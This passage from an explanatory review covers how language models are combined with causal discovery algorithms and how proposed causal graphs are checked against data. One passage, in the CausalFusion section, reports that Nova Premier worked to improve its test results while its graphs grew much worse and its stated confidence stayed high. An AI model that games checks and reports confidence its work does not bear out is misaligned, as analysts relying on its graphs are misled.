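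The program treats any causal direction it takes from the language model as fact. If a direction conflicts with the independence tests, the program discards test results, never the direction, until some graph fits. Li and Russo acknowledge this. Letting the tests overrule a direction would require putting the model's confidence and the strength of the tests on a common scale, which they leave to future work.

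The table shows average F1 on the random graphs with 5,000 simulated observations. The last two columns show the results when the team gave the same claims to the PC variant as hard constraints.

| Variables | Gemini alone | Contradiction-finding program | ABAPC-LLM | PC variant | PC variant with Gemini's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
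| 15 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Gemini's claims helped both programs at every size, but the benefit to ABAPC-LLM fell from 0.14 with 5 variables to 0.02 with 15. With 15 variables, the simpler program did slightly better. Part of the reason is that a mistaken independence test can delete a line that belongs in the graph, and ABAPC-LLM then can't use the model's correct arrow for that line. In one type of 15-variable graph, this happened to 14% of the model's correct arrows.

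The averages also don't show some of the harm from adding the model's claims. In cases where the independence tests were mostly right and the claims mostly wrong, adding the claims lowered F1 by 0.12 on average, because the program kept the wrong directions and discarded correct test results that conflicted with them. The loss was much smaller, at most 0.01 on average, when Gemini saw only the variables' names. Adding descriptions made its claims more accurate in many cases but sometimes made them less accurate.

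### CauTion

*CauTion* starts with three discovery algorithms: PC; GES, which adds and removes arrows in search of the best-scoring graph; and CaMML, a Bayesian method that gives every arrow a direction. It accepts whatever all three agree on and queries the language model only about the remaining pairs of variables.

On the largest test graph, which concerns computer troubleshooting and has 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the 2,850 pairs and were right about 99.6% of those. High scores are easier to reach on this graph because 96% of the pairs have no arrow, so even a graph with no arrows would be right about most pairs. The algorithms still agreed on a wrong answer for about 11 pairs, and the program asks the model about these only if they form part of a loop.

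For the disputed pairs, the program weighs the model's accuracy, a, as measured on a sample of 30 undisputed pairs, against the algorithms' accuracy, b, which it estimates from how well each one agrees with the others. The model's share of the vote is

(a − 0.5)³ / [(a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³].

If the model is right 80% of the time and the algorithms 70%, the model's share is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.008) = 0.77. Suppose two of three equally reliable algorithms find an arrow and the model rejects it. The combined support for the arrow is 0.23 × 2/3 = 0.15, which is below one half, so the program leaves it out. If the model were right 70% of the time and the algorithms 90%, the model's share would be only 0.11. It could not change a two-to-one vote, so the program would not query it.

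Whenever the model's estimated accuracy is higher than the algorithms', its share exceeds one half and its answer is used for every disputed pair. A sample of 30 is small for an estimate that can settle every dispute. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would often score anywhere from 73% to 87%. If the algorithms' accuracy were 80%, the model's share would be about 0.31 at the lower score and 0.65 at the higher one, so chance variation in the sample could determine whether the model's answers or the algorithms' are used.

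The rule also has an odd effect on lines like the one between inflammation and fatigue. PC and GES leave such a line without an arrowhead, and the program counts only definite votes on direction. Only CaMML's vote therefore counts, although the data give no good reason to prefer either direction. Its choice stands unless the language model's estimated accuracy on direction is at least as high as the algorithms'.

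The table compares average F1 scores from tests that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model and 5,000 simulated observations. GES was the best single algorithm on all six graphs. The column for Claude alone gives results for breadth-first prompting.

| Reference graph | Variables | GES alone | Claude alone | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
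| Water treatment | 32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 37 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Barley growing | 48 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Computer troubleshooting | 76 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

*CauTion* emphasises that its lead over other methods that use language models grows with the size of the graph. On the largest graph, its result needed 28 corrections, while the next best of those methods needed 69. But GES, which uses no language model, needed 40. *CauTion*'s F1 gain over GES was largest on the insurance graph, at 0.13, and was between 0.03 and 0.04 on the three biggest graphs.

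CauTion's main strength is that a bad model does little harm. The team repeated the test with five other models, including GPT-5.2 and the small Llama 3.1 8B. On every graph except Cancer, CauTion needed fewer corrections than the other methods that used language models. On Cancer, some of those methods also needed zero corrections. Breadth-first prompting alone needed between 100 and 459 corrections on the barley graph, depending on the model.

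On the patient-monitoring and troubleshooting graphs, the weighted vote did better than a plain majority vote of the three algorithms, which did better than letting the model decide all disputed pairs. All six graphs are public and may have been in the models' training data, but the method also did at least as well as its rivals on a newly made 15-variable graph of an airport.

### Letting the data reject a proposal

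*CauScientist* uses data to test a language model's changes to a causal graph. The program obtains one graph from a discovery algorithm and another from the language model, and starts from whichever has the better BIC. The model then proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. The program accepts the change only if it improves BIC, and otherwise adds it to a list of failures included in the model's input for the next round. The program stops after five statistical rejections in a row.

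This rule would not help with the fatigue example if the data were only observational. Reversing the arrow leaves BIC unchanged, apart from small fitting errors, so the program would reject the reversal and keep its starting direction. *CauScientist* avoids this problem by including experiments on every variable. When an experimenter sets a variable's value, the program ignores that variable's own equation for that observation and checks all the others. Suppose a clinic lowers the inflammation marker with a drug and fatigue falls too. The graph in which fatigue has no causes can't explain the fall, so it gets a worse score. The tests in *CauScientist* therefore cover an easier problem than most observational studies face.

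Even with the veto, combining a language model with a discovery algorithm doesn't always beat using either alone. On the patient-monitoring graph, adding Qwen3-32B to a discovery algorithm reduced the corrections needed from 19.4 to 17.8, compared with 61.8 for Qwen3-32B alone. On the small Cancer graph, however, Qwen3-32B alone was perfect, while its combination with the FCI algorithm averaged an F1 of 0.87. A better BIC is good evidence of a better graph, but it doesn't guarantee one.

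### Letting the model judge the objection

In DMCD, GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from the variables' descriptions, and the data are used only to flag possible errors in it. A program tests whether the data match the independences that the draft implies. It lists pairs of variables that are associated although the draft implies they are independent, and pairs that the draft links although they show little association in the data. GPT-5.2 receives the list and decides what to change.

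KaPatel and colleagues give a sensible reason for not following the tests automatically. An association that appears only because a collider is held fixed should not become an arrow. But the arrangement lets GPT-5.2 dismiss sound evidence against its draft. The draft can also leave out variables that GPT-5.2 considers irrelevant, and the program never tests these, so the data can't bring them back.

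DMCD had a higher F1 than the published results of the data-only algorithms on every dataset tested, from 0.21 against 0.18 on a chemical plant dataset with 33 variables to 0.82 against 0.31 on one version of a dataset from antivirus software. KaPatel and colleagues did not report scores for GPT-5.2's drafts before the data check, so readers can't tell how much of the advantage came from the data and how much from the drafts.

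### Fixed weights for model and data

LLM-CR builds one graph with GPT-4o and another with GES. It keeps the arrows the two graphs share and scores each of the others by a weighted sum of three measures. The measures are the improvement in BIC (weight 0.40), the reduction in any remaining dependence, including curved relations that BIC may miss (0.25), and the language model's support for the arrow (0.35). LLM-CR keeps the arrow if the sum is positive and the arrow doesn't create a loop.

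This resembles a soft prior, but a larger sample barely changes the influence of GPT-4o's opinion, whereas in the Bayesian score it would reduce that influence. The program standardises each measure across the disputed arrows before adding the measures together. Ten times as many patients would raise the BIC improvements for real links about tenfold, but standardising largely cancels the increase, so GPT-4o's opinion has about as much influence in a study of 100,000 people as in one of 1,000.

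The combination had the best F1 on four of five datasets. On the graph of energy use in children with cerebral palsy, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.50 for GES. On the graph of their gait after surgery, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.79 for GES alone. The data-based part of the combination came from GES, so adding the language model made the gait graph less accurate.

### Asking which algorithm to trust

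A language model can also rate causal discovery algorithms instead of proposing arrows itself. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs six such algorithms on many resampled versions of the data and records how often each one finds a given link. If the average frequency across the algorithms is clearly above or below a threshold, the program accepts or rejects the link without using the model. In borderline cases, GPT-5.5 rates each algorithm from 0 to 10 for that link, based on the algorithm's assumptions, a summary of the data and the meaning of the variables. The program then recalculates the average with these ratings as weights.

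A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it. If the six algorithms find a link in 20% to 60% of the resampled datasets, GPT-5.5's ratings can't raise the result to 70%, and they can't add a link that none of the algorithms found. The ratings can still reflect the model's own causal assumptions. The prompt names the variables and shows which algorithms support the link, so a model that treats the link as plausible can give those algorithms high ratings.

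The results do not rule out this suspicion. On five famous graphs with simulated data, the method made fewer errors than any of its six algorithms. On three datasets of real measurements, it tied with the best single algorithm on one, did slightly better on another and slightly worse on the third. The famous graphs are the ones GPT-5.5 is most likely to have memorised. When asked directly for the Asia graph, GPT-5.5 reproduced it without a mistake, which Li and colleagues regard as a possible sign of memorisation. However, simulated data also suit the algorithms better than real measurements do, so memorisation may not fully explain the method's better results on the famous graphs.

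In this method, GPT-5.5 only rates algorithms, with one exception. If a line still has no arrowhead after the other steps, usually because the algorithms could not orient it, the program asks GPT-5.5 to choose the direction.

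## How can a proposed causal graph be checked against data?

A causal graph makes testable predictions through the arrows it leaves out. If smoking makes people breathless only by damaging their lungs, then smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs should be equally breathless, and an analyst can check whether they are. Such checks can disprove a graph but cannot prove it correct, and they are least useful for graphs with many arrows, which language models often propose. Negative controls and experiments can catch errors that these checks miss.

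### What a missing arrow predicts

Suppose a language model proposes that smoking (A) causes lung damage (B), which causes breathlessness (C), which causes inactivity (D). The chain A → B → C → D has arrows between three of the six pairs of variables, and each of the other three pairs gives a prediction.

| Pair with no arrow | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Independent with B held fixed | Compare the breathlessness of smokers and non-smokers with the same lung damage |
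| B and D | Independent with C held fixed | Compare the inactivity of equally breathless people with different lung damage |
| A and D | Independent with C held fixed | Compare the inactivity of equally breathless smokers and non-smokers |

If the relations are linear, the analyst can use partial correlations. Suppose that in a sample of 200 people, A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and so do B and C. The chain then predicts a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between A and C. If the sample shows 0.40 instead, the correlation that remains with B held fixed is

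(0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

If the chain were correct, only about 0.5% of samples would give a value this far from zero, so the prediction has failed. The test doesn't show why. Smoking may cause breathlessness by a second route, or poverty may contribute to both. The chain could even be correct if the clinic measured lung damage crudely, because people with the same recorded score would differ in actual damage.

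The chain implies four other independences, such as that smoking is independent of inactivity when lung damage is held fixed. If the relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, these four follow from the three in the table, so testing them would add little. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) presents an algorithm for finding the necessary tests when some variables are unmeasured, and gives an example of a graph that implies 753 independences, of which only five need testing.

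Even if all three predictions hold, the chain may still be wrong, because its equivalence class also contains the reversed chain, a graph whose arrows run outwards from B, and one whose arrows run outwards from C.

### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

Even a correct graph usually fails some of its tests. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which true graphs failed up to 20% of their tests, even after standard corrections for running many tests. The number of failures therefore means little without a baseline.

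The permutation test compares the proposed graph with many copies whose variable names have been shuffled. Each copy keeps the pattern of arrows but has the names assigned to positions at random, and the program counts how many of its predictions fail. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs that have no more failures than the proposed one. Every shuffled graph makes the same number of predictions as the original, so the proposed graph can't have fewer failures just because it makes fewer predictions.

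The four variables can be ordered in the chain in 24 ways. The table shows how many of each ordering's predictions would fail if the data came from A → B → C → D and every independence test gave the right answer.

| Failed predictions, out of three | Arrangements | p-value of a graph with this many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2/24 = 0.083 |
| 1 | 2 | 4/24 = 0.167 |
| 2 | 14 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
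| 3 | 6 | 24/24 = 1 |

The true chain and its reverse both have no failures, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.083, and even the true graph can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A chain of five variables could, since its lowest possible p-value is 2/120, or 0.017.

To deal with this problem, Eulig and colleagues first calculate what share of the shuffled graphs imply the same independences as the proposed one. If the share is above the threshold, they treat the graph as unfalsifiable by this method and draw no conclusion. This happens with the four-variable chain at a threshold of 0.05. For other graphs, a p-value at or below the threshold means there is no evidence against the graph from this test, and a higher one means the graph is "falsified". That word is strong, because the graph has only failed to beat its shuffled versions. In one of the team's simulations, some true graphs with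 ten variables also failed when there were only ten observations.

The team also applied the test to three real datasets for which experts had agreed on a graph or the system's design suggested one.

| Dataset | Variables | Arrows | Failed predictions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling in cells | 11 | 19 | 8% | 0.031 |
| Cars' fuel consumption | 6 | 9 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Response times in a cloud service | 39 | 40 | 22% | 0.00 |

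All three graphs passed. The team then introduced errors, and on average the altered graphs failed once they needed half as many corrections as they had arrows. The test can therefore detect a moderately bad graph. But the car graph passed although half of its predictions were wrong, because nearly all of its shuffled versions did worse. Passing shows that a graph has some relation to the data, but an analyst needs much stronger evidence to choose an adjustment set. The share of failed predictions is as important as the p-value.

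Discovery algorithms like PC build their graphs from independences in the data, so finding the same independences again is not new evidence. Such tests are more informative for a graph that a language model draws from variable names alone, because the model has not used the data. The exception is when its training text included papers that analysed the same dataset, as it probably did for the protein data.

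### Graphs that cannot fail

Suppose the model adds an arrow directly from smoking to inactivity. The graph no longer predicts that equally breathless smokers and non-smokers are equally inactive, so there is one fewer prediction to test against the data. Two more arrows would join every pair of variables and leave no predictions to test. This complete graph would fit any dataset, even one in which all four variables are unrelated. The manual for DAGitty, a program that lists a graph's testable predictions, makes the general point that graphs with fewer arrows are easier to falsify (*Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty*, 2015).

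Kumar and colleagues found that language models answering pairwise questions tend to propose far too many arrows, which leaves fewer independences to test. DeepSeek's graph of gait after surgery, for example, left only two of its 28 pairs of variables to check with independence tests. Ranking such graphs by their number of failed predictions is therefore a seriously flawed method, because it tends to favour the models that propose the most arrows. The permutation test does not favour a complete graph, because every shuffled version of that graph also implies no independences and the result is inconclusive.

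An analyst can also check for unnecessary arrows. For each arrow, the analyst holds the effect's other direct causes fixed and tests whether the cause and effect are still associated. If the association disappears, the arrow may not belong in the graph. In a large sample, this test would probably remove the arrow from smoking to inactivity, but in a small one it could also remove real arrows whose effects are weak. The test also can't correct an arrow's direction, because two associated variables, such as inflammation and fatigue, pass whichever way the arrow points.

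### Checking a model's answers against each other

An analyst can also run the same discovery algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether all the resulting graphs could describe one system. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2024) designed this check for discovery algorithms and called it *self-compatibility*. Leaving out a mediator can correctly add an arrow, but the choice of other variables should never reverse one. In one of the team's examples, the PC algorithm infers that X causes Y when it is given one additional variable, and that Y causes X when it is given a different one, so at least one of the two graphs is wrong.

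In 100 simulated datasets, algorithms' outputs with more contradictions tended to have more errors (a correlation of 0.52 after allowing for the density of the true graph). A contradiction is evidence against the algorithm rather than any particular graph, because an algorithm can draw the full graph correctly and still make mistakes on a subset of the variables. Complete graphs pass this check too. An algorithm that sorts the variables by some arbitrary rule, draws every possible arrow in that order and adds a hidden common cause to every pair will never produce contradictory graphs.

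*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) applies the method to language models. A model's answer about whether one variable causes another is in effect a graph of two variables. If a model answers that smoking causes lung damage and that lung damage causes breathlessness, but that smoking doesn't cause breathlessness, at least one answer is probably wrong. All three could be right only if smoking also affected breathlessness by another route that exactly cancelled the effect through lung damage. The paper estimates the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove all such contradictions.

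Researchers asked several models about seven variables, such as income, literacy and life expectancy, measured across 179 countries. Only one set of answers had no contradictions, and it linked every pair of variables. Among sets with at most two-thirds of the possible links, answers from more capable models generally contradicted each other less.

The scoring may be too strict, however. Jahn and Janzing's rule requires the model to report a common cause whenever a third variable causes both members of a pair. Smoking causes both lung damage and breathlessness, so the required answer for that pair is "yes". But if smoking affects breathlessness only through lung damage, it doesn't confound the two, and a model that correctly answered "no" would lose a point.

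Jahn and Janzing's other score uses effect sizes. Suppose that income, sanitation and life expectancy are standardised, that every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and that a model treats each correlation as a causal effect, so that income raises sanitation by 0.5 and each of them raises life expectancy by 0.5. The part of income's effect on life expectancy that passes through sanitation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the other 0.25 must be direct. The correlation between sanitation and life expectancy should then be 0.5 from sanitation's own effect, plus 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 because income raises both, for a total of 0.625. The observed correlation is only 0.5, so all three effects can be correct only if some hidden common cause happens to contribute exactly −0.125.

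Jahn and Janzing consider such coincidences implausible. Their score is negative when the claims require more hidden confounding taken together than they do one pair at a time. Many of the language models scored below zero on average, while randomly generated effects scored above it. The prompts included the correlations, and a model that copied them as effects could never score above zero, so copying may explain some of the poor results. Because random effects scored above zero, a good score is also only weak evidence that the claims are correct.

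### Revising a graph until it passes

When a graph fails its tests, researchers can show the results to the language model and ask for a better graph. In *CausalFusion*, Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues built a program that does this for up to five rounds. In each round, the program tests the graph's predictions, looks for unnecessary arrows and runs the permutation test. The language model then receives the results and outputs a revised graph with a confidence score. The program stops early if the score reaches 0.80.

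The team tried three models from 2024 and 2025 on two problems: Amazon delivery stations running out of capacity and a simulated online shop. The table shows how many corrections each model's graph needed before and after revision.

| Problem | Model | First draft | Final graph | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery stations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Delivery stations | Nova Pro | 6 | 3 | 0.80 |
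| Delivery stations | Nova Premier | 11 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Online shop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Online shop | Nova Pro | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Online shop | Nova Premier | 5 | 18 | 0.95 |

Revision helped Nova Pro and barely affected Claude, but it made Nova Premier's graphs much worse. For the online shop, which has seven variables and therefore 21 pairs, Nova Premier's final graph was wrong about 18 pairs. Casadei and colleagues found that this model put far more effort into improving the test results than the others did. Its stated confidence did not reflect the decline in its graphs.

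The delivery results are harder to interpret because the experts' graph may itself be wrong. It has no arrow from a station's package volume to its utilisation, although Amazon calculates utilisation by dividing that volume by capacity. A model that inferred this arrow from the association between the two would lose a point. The experts' graph also has only seven arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have needed just seven corrections. For the online shop, the correct graph is known because the team wrote the equations that generated the data.

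Repeatedly revising a graph against the same data makes a pass weaker evidence that the graph is correct. Suppose a worthless graph has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a model tries five unrelated worthless graphs on the same data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With twenty graphs, it is 64%. The chance may be higher still if the model is shown which predictions failed, because it can then fit the graph to chance patterns in the sample.

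The remedy is to hold some data out. The analyst splits the patients at random into two groups, lets the model revise its graph any number of times using one group, and tests the final graph once on the other. A pattern that arose by chance in the first group is unlikely to recur in the second. Eulig and colleagues did this for graphs from discovery algorithms, using half of the data to build each graph and half to test it. Casadei and colleagues do not describe holding any data out. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) instead keeps the overall chance of a false finding below a limit set in advance as language-model agents run one test after another.

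Held-out data protect only against a graph fitting the data by chance. If a graph passes its tests because arrows were added until there was nothing left to test, it will pass on the second group of patients too. An unmeasured confounder will distort both groups in the same way.

Giving a program the final decision limits how a language model can change the graph during revision. *CauTion* criticises revision loops in general because a language model's errors can affect any arrow. In one run of *CauScientist*, the graph was one correction away from the true graph, but the model kept proposing plausible arrows that the data didn't support, and the program's BIC check rejected them. In *CausalFusion*, by contrast, the model decides what to do about a failed test.

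### Negative controls

Independence tests are least useful for checking the assumption that worries analysts most, that they have measured every confounder. If every measured confounder has an arrow to both the treatment and the outcome, and the treatment has an arrow to the outcome, the graph may imply no independences to test. A *negative control* makes a test possible by adding a variable known to have no arrow from the treatment or no arrow to the outcome.

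Suppose statin users have fewer heart attacks than other people of the same age, sex and cholesterol level. The drug may be working, or people who take statins may be more careful about their health. The analyst can check whether statin users also have fewer injuries from car crashes. No one expects a statin to prevent these injuries, so if the adjustment set accounts for carefulness, statin use and crash injuries should be unrelated. If statin users do have fewer crash injuries, some confounding probably remains, and the estimate for heart attacks is suspect.

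In the earlier linear example of a missing confounder, where T = U + e₁ and Y = U + e₂, regressing Y on T gave a coefficient of 0.5 although the true effect was zero. Regressing a control outcome N = U + e₃ on T would also give 0.5. The analyst wouldn't know that T has no effect on Y, but would know that it has none on N, so the second coefficient would reveal the problem. Subtracting N's coefficient from Y's would give the correct effect of zero here, but only because U affects Y and N equally, which an analyst can rarely assume.

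A treatment can also serve as a negative control. Researchers who suspect that smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight can compare the mother's smoking with the father's. Both are related to the family's income and habits, but the father's should affect the fetus much less. The placebo in the Coronary Drug Project served the same purpose.

A negative control detects only the confounding that it shares with the main analysis. Using car crashes as the control outcome might reveal that statin users are more careful, but not that doctors prescribe statins to patients with a family history of heart disease. The treatment must also have no effect on the control outcome. A drug that causes drowsiness may well affect car crashes, which would raise a false alarm. A language model could suggest control outcomes, but someone who knows the treatment should confirm that it doesn't affect them. A failed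 negative control is evidence that a hidden confounder exists, whereas an E-value shows how strong one would have to be to explain away the association.

### Experiments and accidents

An experiment can settle the direction of an arrow, which independence tests often can't. If an experimenter changes one variable and leaves the rest alone, only the variables it affects should respond. The table shows the expected results for each of the four graphs in the chain's equivalence class.

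| Graph | Changing B affects | Changing C affects |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → D | C and D | D |
| A ← B → C → D | A, C and D | D |
| A ← B ← C → D | A | A, B and D |
| A ← B ← C ← D | A | A and B |

Two experiments would distinguish these graphs, because each graph implies a different combination of results. But a real treatment may affect more than its target. A drug meant to relieve breathlessness might also make people sleepy, and the analyst could wrongly attribute the resulting inactivity to the change in breathlessness.

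Biologists can run such experiments in bulk. Newsham, Kovačević and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Zero-shot Inference of Causal Structures in Biology*, used data from an experiment that suppressed genes one at a time in human cells. They compared the cells with controls whose treatment targeted no gene, and counted an effect wherever another gene's activity changed significantly. With 100 genes, they had 9,900 possible effects for checking the answers of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. The experiment can't distinguish direct from indirect effects, so the team asked the model only whether one gene had a causal effect on another.

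For the genes ATR and CD47, the experiment found an effect of ATR on CD47 but not the reverse. Given only the names, Gemma assigned a probability of 0.25 to an effect of ATR on CD47 and 0.15 to the reverse. When the prompt included passages from papers describing the link, the first probability rose to at least 0.75 and the second fell to 0. When it included a false sentence denying the link, both were 0. Because the model's answers changed with the text in the prompt, even when that text was false, an independent experimental result is a useful check. That result applies only to the conditions of the experiment, and suppressing ATR in a different type of cell might have a different effect.

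When an experiment is impossible, an unusual event may replace it. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) tests a graph by how an extreme value in one variable spreads to others, and a single event can be enough. Suppose a patient at the fatigue clinic catches an infection that raises the inflammation marker to a level seen in one patient in 10,000, and the patient's fatigue score then rises to a level seen in one in 1,000. If fatigue caused inflammation and not the other way round, the infection would have left fatigue unchanged, and a score this high would be a coincidence with a probability of 0.001. If inflammation causes fatigue, the high score is unsurprising, so this one patient provides evidence about the causal direction that a million ordinary patients could not.

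This reasoning assumes that the infection affects fatigue only through inflammation, which is doubtful because a fever can also disrupt sleep. It also assumes that the clinic chose the patient because of the infection. Choosing the patient because of the extreme fatigue score would make the coincidence less surprising. Orchard and colleagues' broader principle is that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If the marker had reached only a one-in-20 level while fatigue reached a one-in-10,000 level, inflammation would be unlikely to explain the fatigue. The probability would typically be no more than 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002.

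### From several graphs to one estimate

These checks often leave several graphs with different adjustment sets. *CausalGuard*, published in May 2026, combines the graphs into one estimate with an interval.

The program draws many graphs at random, using the language model's probability for each arrow. It deletes an arrow if its two variables have no significant association in the data when the other direct causes of the variable it points to are held fixed. It then weights each remaining graph by its BIC score and prior probability, much as in the soft-prior formula, and adds the weights of graphs that lead to the same adjustment set. For example, if three adjustment sets have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give effect estimates of 2.0, 2.4 and 5.0, the combined estimate is their weighted average, 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 2.42.

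To produce an interval, the program calculates a rough effect for each person under each adjustment set. Suppose a regression predicts an outcome of 7 for a patient with treatment and 5 without it. The patient had a 50% chance of treatment, received it, and had an outcome of 8. The patient's rough effect is the predicted difference plus the prediction error divided by the probability of treatment, or (7 − 5) + (8 − 7)/0.5 = 4. *CausalGuard* averages these values across adjustment sets, using the same weights. It then uses conformal prediction to widen a preliminary interval until it covers about 90% of the averaged values for people it had set aside.

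On a simulated version of an infant health study, where the true effects are known, the intervals covered 99.9% of the effects and were 10.9 wide on average. Two methods that ignored uncertainty about the graph also covered all or nearly all the effects, but their intervals were about 18 wide. On the protein data, the intervals were wider than those of the other methods, at 4.3 compared with 2.4 and 2.5. On a version of LaLonde's job-training data, they were less than half as wide as the alternatives but still spanned about $37,000, compared with an average programme effect of $1,794.

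The language model had little influence on the intervals for real data. In small samples of the protein and job-training data, replacing its probabilities with uniform or reversed ones changed the interval's width by 0.1% to 6.7%. In artificial data designed to make the graph ambiguous, the change was 28% to 38%. The small effect on real data is reassuring if the model is wrong, but it also means that most of the benefit came from other parts of the program.

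*CausalGuard* also relies on information about when each variable was measured. In one test, the team added a collider between treatment and outcome. Forcing a standard method to adjust for it tripled the typical error and cut coverage to 82%. *CausalGuard* avoided this mistake because the team had labelled the collider as post-treatment, and the program never adjusts for post-treatment variables.

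The 90% guarantee applies to the weighted average of the rough effects, not to the true effect of the treatment. The two agree in large samples only if the weight concentrates on valid adjustment sets and some further statistical conditions hold. If an important confounder is missing from the data, the interval can be narrow and correctly calibrated for the weighted average but centred away from the true effect.

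## Which parts of a causal analysis should a model be allowed to decide?

Few researchers object to using a language model to summarise a dataset or explain an algorithm. Researchers disagree about whether a model may supply causal claims, such as an arrow in a causal graph, its direction or a confounder, and about who must approve those claims first. The evidence supports letting a model propose them, as long as analysts record which claims came from the model and a person decides whether to accept any that data can't correct.

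### The strict position

In June 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed letting an agent (a language model that can run other programs) inspect data, look up background papers, explain each method's assumptions and run the algorithm the user picks. Under their proposal, the agent may not supply arrows, directions, priors, constraints or causal conclusions.

Zheng and colleagues' argument concerns *provenance*, the record of where each part of a result came from. If the PC algorithm draws an arrow, a critic knows that it follows from certain independence tests and assumptions, and can challenge those. If a language model also influenced the graph, the critic couldn't tell where the arrow came from. They therefore count provenance as part of what an arrow means. They also worry about small decisions that an agent might make without reporting them, such as dropping a variable, turning a hint about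 timing into a fixed rule, or adding an arrowhead to make a graph easier to read.

They propose five criteria for an agent's help:

- *Separation*: the agent's suggestions stay outside the discovery algorithm.
- *Visibility*: the user can see every assumption, choice of method and change to the data.
- *Traceability*: each part of the graph links back to the data, settings and user decisions behind it.
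- *Reversibility*: the user can inspect or undo any step that the agent supported.
- *User approval*: background knowledge becomes a constraint only if the user agrees to it.

The team built the online platform causal-learn+ to meet these criteria. After a user uploads a dataset, the agent summarises the variables and flags missing values. It can suggest rescaling or excluding a variable, but nothing changes unless the user accepts. It then lists suitable algorithms with their assumptions, and the user picks one. Ordinary code runs the algorithm, with no language model involved, and the agent explains the resulting graph.

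Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a personality questionnaire that nearly 20,000 people completed. It has 50 statements, ten for each of five traits, and the algorithm looks for hidden variables behind the answers. The agent is allowed to point out that one hidden variable resembles conscientiousness, but not to present this interpretation as confirmed or adjust the algorithm's settings until the expected traits appear. The graph comes from a 2024 study, so the example shows how to divide the work but doesn't test whether the agent improves it.

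### How a model can still influence the graph

Even under these rules, an agent can affect the graph through the algorithm it recommends. Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, ran 20 discovery algorithms on the records of 1,808 women who had developed diabetes in pregnancy. One arrow appeared in 17 of the 20 graphs, but others appeared in only one. A different algorithm may therefore produce a very different graph. Users without training in these methods, whom causal-learn+ is meant to help, are probably the most likely to accept the agent's recommendation.

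The approval rule can also, in effect, let the model supply constraints. For example, an agent may suggest that one variable comes before another, and the suggestion becomes a constraint once the user approves it, even if the user hasn't checked it. In practice, the strict position becomes the more moderate one, which allows a model's claim into the analysis once a named person has accepted it. How well either position works depends on how carefully that person checks.

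Analysts can also lose track of provenance without using a language model. Some of the algorithms in the diabetes study returned an equivalence class, and the team picked one graph from it at random. When the team merged the 20 graphs, its program reversed any arrow that would have closed a loop and didn't mark the reversals, so a reader of the merged graph can't tell which directions came from the data. Provenance is a sound requirement, but it applies to every step of an analysis, so it isn't a special reason to exclude language models.

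### Letting the model guide the search

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a similar position a year earlier in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*. They reject using a model's claims as hard constraints or soft priors, but they make one large exception by letting the model suggest which graphs an algorithm should try.

One of their reasons comes from an experiment in which they entered GPT-4's claims as soft priors on 14 small datasets. When the prompts contained unreliable background text, most of the wrong claims survived in the final graphs. They also object that programs add a score for the model's claims to a score for the data, although the two are on different scales. This is a fair criticism of programs that award arbitrary bonus points, but it doesn't apply to the log-odds of a real probability, which Bayes' rule adds to the log-probability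 of the data. Their most general argument is that models predict each word from the words before it, an order that has nothing to do with causes. But a model that writes word by word can still state a correct causal claim.

In their alternative, a model proposes starting graphs and changes to them, and a score such as BIC selects among them. This gives the model more power than they seem to intend. Their program first removes pairs of variables that the model rates as very unlikely to be causally related. Unless the search can restore those pairs, the model's rating determines that they have no arrow. When two graphs score equally well, as with inflammation and fatigue, a search that starts from the model's direction also cannot improve the score by reversing it. Reporting the whole equivalence class would solve the second problem but not the first.

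Hiremath and colleagues' method, Guess2Graph, limits the model further, to choosing the order of PC's independence tests. The order would not matter if every test gave the right answer, but in a small sample, each test of a real line could delete it by mistake. If each test independently had a 5% chance of doing so, a real line would remain after ten tests 60% of the time and after four tests 81% of the time. PC holds fixed only variables that are still connected to the pair it is testing, so deleting false lines early reduces the number of tests on real ones. Guess2Graph therefore starts with the lines that the model predicts are false.

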